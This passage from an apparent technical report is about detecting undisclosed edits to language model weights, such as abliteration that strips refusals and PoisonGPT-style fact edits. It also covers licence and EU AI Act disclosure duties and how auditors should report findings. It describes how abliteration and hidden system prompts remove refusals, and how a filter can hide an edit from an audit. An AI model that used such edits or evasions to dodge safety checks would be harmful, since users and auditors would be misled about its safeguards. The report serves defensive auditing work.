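Without direct tests, measurements of edited models can at least give a lower limit on the number of queries needed to detect an edit. Abliterlitics measured KL divergence on the first token of replies to 100 harmless prompts. The divergence was about 0.002 for several abliterated versions of Gemma 4 E4B, including one called heretic.

Stein's lemma, a standard result in statistics, links this number to the best possible test. If the auditor fixes the false positive rate and knows both models' probabilities exactly, the chance of missing the edit after n independent tokens shrinks roughly as e^(−nD), where D is the KL divergence. To bring it down to 1%, the auditor needs

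n = ln(100) / D = 4.6 / 0.002 ≈ 2,300 first tokens

This is optimistic, since the lemma describes very large samples. A normal approximation with a 5% false positive rate gives about 3,900. A real auditor would need still more, because they also don't know the edited model's probabilities.

Longer answers contain more evidence. If every token differed as much as the first, a 50-token answer would have a KL divergence of 0.1, and the ideal test would need only about 80 answers. Abliterlitics measured only first tokens, so nobody knows whether later tokens differ by more or less.

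The edit is far easier to detect with the right prompts. On 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test, the original model refused 277 and heretic refused 18. The original complied with all 100 requests that concern copyrighted text, so its refusals all came from the other 300, of which heretic refused 17.

Five of those 300 requests, chosen at random, would be enough. The auditor could flag the service if it refuses two or fewer. At the measured rates, this test would wrongly flag the original about 0.4% of the time and miss heretic about 0.2% of the time. The auditor can measure the original's refusal rate on a local copy beforehand, so they don't need to know how someone made the edit.

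The same five requests would miss SDFT, which refuses as often as the original. They would also miss treadon-disin, which was edited to reduce hedging rather than refusals. It refused 266 requests, nearly as many as the original, but its KL divergence on harmless prompts was 0.296. By Stein's lemma, an ideal test could detect that difference from the first token of each of about 16 responses.

The choice of prompts therefore largely determines how many queries an audit needs. An auditor who suspects abliteration knows which prompts to choose, but one looking for an edit to an unknown fact, like PoisonGPT's, does not. If one ordinary prompt in 100,000 involved the changed fact, an auditor would need to send about 460,000 random prompts for a 99% chance that at least one involved it.

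A list of important facts would shorten the search but also produce false leads. If the auditor asked 10,000 questions and harmless differences changed 1% of the answers, about 100 answers would differ for reasons unrelated to any edit. That is few enough for the auditor to recheck by rewording the questions. The bigger risk is that the changed fact isn't on the list.

### Innocent reasons for a mismatch

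Identical weights can give different results on the same test. Abliterlitics recorded compliance rates of 99.3% and 98.5% for the bit-identical Gemma uploads by TrevorJS and Infinimind, a difference of three answers on the same 400 requests at temperature 0. The difference must come from the computation or from the language model that judged the answers, so a gap of that size isn't evidence that two models have different weights.

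Measurement mistakes can be much larger. In the same project, 108 of the original's 400 answers were empty at first, although the server reported success. Outdated reference data also made one set of KL divergences about 600 times too high. An auditor can catch errors like these by testing the local copy against itself before testing the provider.

Differences in hardware and server software can also cause false alarms. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same models on two kinds of graphics card, their rank-based test reported a difference in 6% to 9% of trials and an MMD test in 8% to 14%, although both were set to do so in 5%. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to various providers at settings that remove deliberate randomness, and no provider matched the locally generated answers on every prompt. One service left out the space at the start of each answer, and the MMD test flagged it in every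 trial. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the rate fell to 21%.

Providers may also choose their own sampling settings. In *ESF*, false alarms appeared once the service sampled from the 100 most likely tokens instead of the 50 on the auditor's list. Bai and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 11.2% with one prompt and 2.8% with five. The lower figure is hard to trust because a single unexpected token raises the alarm, so more prompts should produce more false alarms.

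A change of temperature raises every probability to the same power and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. *RESF* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses this pattern to distinguish a temperature change from a change in the weights. For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, halving the temperature squares these values and rescales them to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. No temperature would produce 0.78, 0.02 and 0.20, so those probabilities would mean that something else had changed.

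Newer tests are designed to tolerate more of these differences. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes an audit with 80 queries that flagged 78% of substitutions by a different model and only 8% of small temperature changes. But the audit also flagged 61% of changes in reasoning effort, a setting for how long a model works on a problem before it answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) scores the provider's text with the published weights and treats a range of temperatures, system prompts and server software as honest. Widening that range reduces false alarms but makes small edits easier to miss.

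Quantisation is a particular problem because it changes the weights. Gao and colleagues allowed for two number formats by flagging an endpoint only if it differed from the local model in both. This keeps the false positive rate at its intended level if the provider serves the unmodified model in either format. An auditor looking for abliteration could add 8-bit and 4-bit copies to the comparison in the same way, though this would somewhat reduce the test's statistical power.

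System prompts and filters are harder to allow for, since they can change the behaviour under test. A hidden instruction to ignore safety rules can make an unedited model comply with harmful requests, much as abliteration does. Conversely, a separate filter that blocks harmful requests before they reach the model can hide an abliteration, because the customer still sees refusals. A service running a model abliterated with heretic would then pass the five-request test.

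### What a mismatch proves

If a test rejects a service after the auditor has allowed for noise, the service as a whole behaves differently from the auditor's reference. A customer who paid for the published model could have grounds to complain, but the result doesn't establish that anyone edited the weights. Zhu and colleagues' test flagged Nebius's and Novita's Llama 3.2 3B endpoints in more than 95% of trials but didn't identify a cause. Log-probability tracking flagged 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints over four months. The researchers had asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, and none explained them, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

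The pattern of differences can narrow the possible explanations. A service that matches the original model on ordinary prompts but almost never refuses harmful ones is probably running an uncensored model or a hidden system prompt. To check for a hidden system prompt, the auditor could ask the provider for it, add it to the local copy and repeat the test.

A match covers only the prompts in the test. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied Gao and colleagues' test to unofficial resellers of commercial models, warns against treating a pass as proof of faithful service. For a suspected abliteration, the auditor should at least require a match on harmful prompts. Some services make that check difficult. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) considers auditors who can't choose the prompts and see only summaries of a model's reasoning.

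With access to log-probabilities, the auditor would need fewer queries because they wouldn't have to estimate probabilities from random samples. For small changes, the KL divergence is about half the average squared change in log-probability, so a divergence of 0.002 corresponds to a typical change of √0.004, or about 0.06. This means a token's probability typically rises or falls by about 6%. Without noise, the auditor could detect this from one reply instead of thousands of sampled tokens. But Cai and colleagues found that log-probabilities from the same weights vary with the graphics card and software version. The auditor would have to measure that variation and average over enough prompts to distinguish a change of 0.06 from it.

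Even with perfect log-probabilities, the auditor wouldn't know where to look for a changed fact. Hardware attestation could avoid the search because, regardless of the prompt, it identifies the weights the server loaded. Cai and colleagues measured how much it slowed an 8-billion-weight Llama on one graphics card. With 64 simultaneous requests, total output fell by less than 3%, and the wait for the first token rose by 16%, from 68 to 79 milliseconds.

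## When an edit must be disclosed and what to do with a finding

A test can show that a model differs from the published one, but whether the distributor had to disclose the change depends mainly on the original's licence. The clearest duty is in section 4 of the *Apache 2.0 License*, a common open-source licence, which requires anyone who redistributes modified files to make them carry "prominent notices stating that You changed the files". The notices don't have to describe the change. An uploader who abliterates a model and writes "weights modified" has therefore met this condition, although users still won't know that the model no longer refuses harmful requests.

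The duty applies to edits of any size, even a rank-one edit to a single fact. Snyk, a software security company, describes it as covering major changes, and FOSSA's *Open Source Licenses 101* refers to significant ones, but the licence text covers any modified file. The notice also belongs in the files. The header of a safetensors file can hold free text, so a notice there would stay with the weights when someone copies them without the model card.

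The MIT licence lets anyone publish an edited copy of a model released under it without disclosing the edit, as long as they keep the original copyright and permission notices.

### The Gemma and Llama terms

Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, as noze's *Gemma 4 moves to Apache 2.0* reports. Earlier Gemma models remain under Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, last modified on 1 April 2026, which have almost the same clause requiring a notice on modified files. Apache's clause covers the distribution of copies, so it probably doesn't apply to a service that runs an edited Gemma 4 and sends its customers only text. The older terms also count offering a model through an API as distribution, but this may not help customers much, because the modified files that carry the notice stay on the provider's server.

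Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) has no notice-of-change clause. Distributors must include a copy of the agreement and an attribution file, and display the words "Built with Llama". If they use Llama to create or improve another model, that model's name must begin with "Llama". Under Google's *Gemma model variant naming & attribution guidelines*, uploaders should instead keep "gemma" out of the model's own name and put it later in the repository path or in the description. Both rules help an auditor find the parent model, but neither requires the uploader to mention an edit.

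The Llama licence also incorporates Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which prohibits intentionally removing "safety measures". This appears to rule out abliterating Llama 4 even if the uploader discloses it. The policy also requires telling end users about "known dangers" of an AI system. That could cover an edit that changed the drug dose a model gives, but probably not one that changed its answer about who landed on the moon.

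Google and Meta can terminate the licence of someone who breaches it, and that person must then delete their copies. An auditor usually can't enforce a licence between other people but can report a breach to the developer. Meta provides an e-mail address for this.

### The European rule for modifiers

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, whatever the model's licence. These include writing documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the model. The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version, so the European Commission set out its interpretation in July 2025.

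Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification causes a "significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The suggested indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute, counted in floating-point operations. If the modifier can't find or estimate the original's compute, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk, the AI Act's category for the most advanced models.

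Most closed-form edits fall far below this threshold. One of the Commission's examples is a language model with 1.7 billion weights that took 3.7 × 10²³ operations to train, which puts the threshold at about 1.2 × 10²³. Projecting out a direction takes about four operations per weight: a multiplication and an addition to compute rᵀW, then a multiplication and a subtraction to remove the result. Editing every weight this way would take about 7 × 10⁹ operations, roughly one 18-trillionth of the threshold.

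Preparing an edit can take much more computation than making it. Running this model on a million tokens takes about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ operations, counting two operations per weight for each token. An automated search that did this 1,000 times would use about 1/36,000 of the threshold. Ordinary fine-tuning wouldn't reach the threshold either, because a modifier would need to train on about 12 trillion tokens, a third of the 36 trillion the developer used. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion and describes it as primarily forward-looking.

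The rules are less clear for merges. When someone combines existing weights, the Commission counts the compute used to train those weights towards the new model's total. Two fine-tunes of the same original share nearly all their training, and the guidelines don't specify whether a person who averages them must count that shared compute towards the modification. If so, the merge could exceed the threshold even though averaging takes almost no computation.

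The compute share is also only an indicator. The law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models* treats significant change as the core test and the one-third share as a rule of thumb. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is stricter, describing modifiers as providers specifically when they use more than a third of the compute. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. On CMS's reading, the Commission could argue that removing refusals from one of the most advanced models significantly changes its systemic risk. That would be much harder to argue for a small model or a single altered fact.

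Even a modifier who became a provider might not have to disclose a closed-form edit. Their duties cover only the modification. If they release the model under a free and open-source licence, without charging for it, they are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model has systemic risk. They would still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the data used to train the modification, but a closed-form edit may not have used any training data.

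The rule seems to be unchanged since 2025. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 regulation that amended the AI Act, postponed the rules for high-risk systems and banned apps that create sexual images of people without their consent. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) summarises the amendments and mentions none that affects modifiers.

A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, took a different approach for the largest models, but the governor vetoed it. Under the bill, a version fine-tuned with less than a fixed amount of compute counted as a derivative of the original model, as did a copy modified by means other than fine-tuning. The original developer's duties would therefore have covered closed-form edits, and the person who made the edit would not have been required to disclose it.

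### What model hubs require and scan for

Hugging Face leaves most disclosure to the uploader. According to its course, users can publish a model without a model card. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, uploaders can name a base model, and the site then infers whether the new model is an adapter, a merge, a quantised version or a fine-tune. None of these describes a direct edit to the weights, so an uploader declaring an abliteration would have to choose "fine-tune" as the closest match. OpenCSG's *Model Tree* shows the same four kinds of derivative on another hub.

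The documentation doesn't require a label for altered safety behaviour. Uploaders can add their own tags, such as "abliterated", or the standard tag "not-for-all-audiences", which makes visitors click through a warning before they see the model card. In *Add the "Not-For-All-Audiences" Tag*, Hugging Face employee no-mad asked one uploader to add that tag to a published model. The warning is about sensitive content, though, so users can't learn from it whether anyone has changed the weights.

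Hugging Face scans every file for malware each time someone updates a repository, according to its *Malware Scanning* page. Its *Pickle Scanning* page describes a separate check of pickle files, which can run hidden code when a user loads the model. The company also uses two outside scanners, described on its *Third-party scanner* pages for Protect AI and JFrog. Protect AI's scanner searches for pickle, Keras and other exploits, and JFrog's analyzes code inside model files.

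None of these scans tests how a model behaves. An abliterated checkpoint in safetensors format contains no malicious code, so it should pass them all. A user could easily mistake that result for evidence that nobody has tampered with the model.

Hugging Face's content policy bans "intentionally deceptive Content", including disinformation, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The company can remove content and suspend accounts for violations, as ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* notes. The ban would probably cover a model like PoisonGPT if someone uploaded it to mislead people. But Hugging Face would have to show intent, and the ban doesn't clearly apply to an uploader who forgot to mention an abliteration.

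Hubs could also test how models behave. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that automatically tested apps on Hugging Face and identified those that could generate intimate images of people without their consent. A similar system could send harmful requests to uploaded language models and compare their refusals with those of the declared parent. It would catch many abliterations but few fact edits, and the hub would have to pay to run every model it tested.

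### Reporting a finding

An auditor who finds an apparent edit should write the report so that someone else can check it and the uploader can answer it.

1. Record the SHA-256 hash of every file in both checkpoints, the revisions, the download dates and the source of the original. Explain how you verified the original, for example with the publisher's signature. Keep a copy of the candidate, because the uploader can replace or delete it.

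2. State which of the three questions the evidence answers: whether the file changed, how, or to what effect.

3. Give each test's detection rate and false positive rate, along with the number and type of models behind them. If nobody has measured these rates, write that. Add an estimate of how common edited models are, which the reader needs to interpret a flag.

4. Have a second person repeat the analysis with their own download of the original, preferably before they know the result. Keep the code and data available, unlike HonestAGI in the Pangu dispute.

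5. Ask the uploader which checkpoint they started from and what they changed before alleging concealment. Two weeks is a reasonable time to wait for an answer, although the auditor may need to alert the hub sooner if the model is dangerous and many people are using it.

The last step also protects the auditor from making a public accusation on weak evidence, as Ko did against Upstage.

Suppose a model card describes an upload as an unmodified copy of Gemma 4 12B. Without running the model, the auditor compares its weights with a verified original and finds that 654 of the 666 tensors are bit-identical. The other 12 are the writer matrices in layers 18 to 23. Their weight differences have a rank-one energy of about 0.99 and share one output direction. In each matrix, the change is nearly opposite to the original's component along that direction, with a cosine of −0.99 or lower.

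| Question | Finding | Evidence and error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Does the file differ from the original? | Yes | Direct comparison of tensors, with practically no false positives |
| What kind of edit is it? | Probably a directional projection | Pattern in 12 matrices. The combined tests have no published error rate; rank-one energy alone had a false positive rate of 11% in Hurtado's test |
| How does the edit affect behaviour? | Unknown | Not tested |
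| Did the uploader mean to conceal it? | Unknown | Weights can't show intent |

A format conversion or a LoRA is unlikely to explain why 654 tensors are unchanged and the other 12 match the projection formula so closely.

The uploader may still have acted in good faith. They could have picked the wrong file from their own disk, or copied a model whose card no longer mentioned the edit. The auditor can check the second possibility by comparing the 12 tensors with those of known abliterated models. An exact match would suggest that somebody else made the edit, though the uploader may still have known about it.

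The auditor can report a missing notice without establishing intent, because the Apache license requires modified files to be marked regardless of why they were changed. The auditor can also fairly write that the upload isn't an unmodified copy and that someone probably projected a direction out of its weights. Calling it a secretly jailbroken model would go beyond the evidence, since the auditor hasn't tested its refusals and doesn't know who edited it. Before contacting the uploader, the auditor could send a few harmful requests to both the upload and the original to see whether their refusals differ.

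### Arguments over mandatory disclosure

The main argument for mandatory disclosure is that the person who makes an edit already knows about it, while everyone else has to detect it. A school that downloads a chatbot may rely on its refusals but have nobody who can compare weight matrices. The Commission justifies transparency duties for major modifications similarly, since a change in a model's properties may matter to companies that build on it. Requiring a statement would also make uploaders more accountable, because one who made a false statement couldn't easily claim to have forgotten.

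One argument against requiring disclosure is the burden on developers. The Commission chose a high threshold so that most developers could adapt models without taking on a provider's duties. Many people publish edited models for free, and having to test and document every variant could make them stop. Researchers would then have fewer public models to study. Hurtado's detector, for example, depended on public abliterated checkpoints. Researchers also sometimes need to withhold the details of an edit for a while, for example to test whether reviewers can find it.

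Disclosure rules can also discourage honesty. Labeling a Llama 4 upload "abliterated" reveals an apparent breach of Meta's policy, so an uploader is less likely to attract attention by omitting the label. A hub that removed every model with such a label would create the same incentive to omit it.

These objections are much stronger against full documentation than against a short notice that names the parent model and the type of edit. Apache 2.0 already requires part of that notice, and a hub could collect the rest by adding "direct weight edit" to its list of relationships between models. Uploaders could select it in a few seconds. Researchers could have a temporary exemption for blind tests. People who wanted to deceive users would still lie, but the hub could then act on the false declaration without working out why a model card didn't mention the edit.
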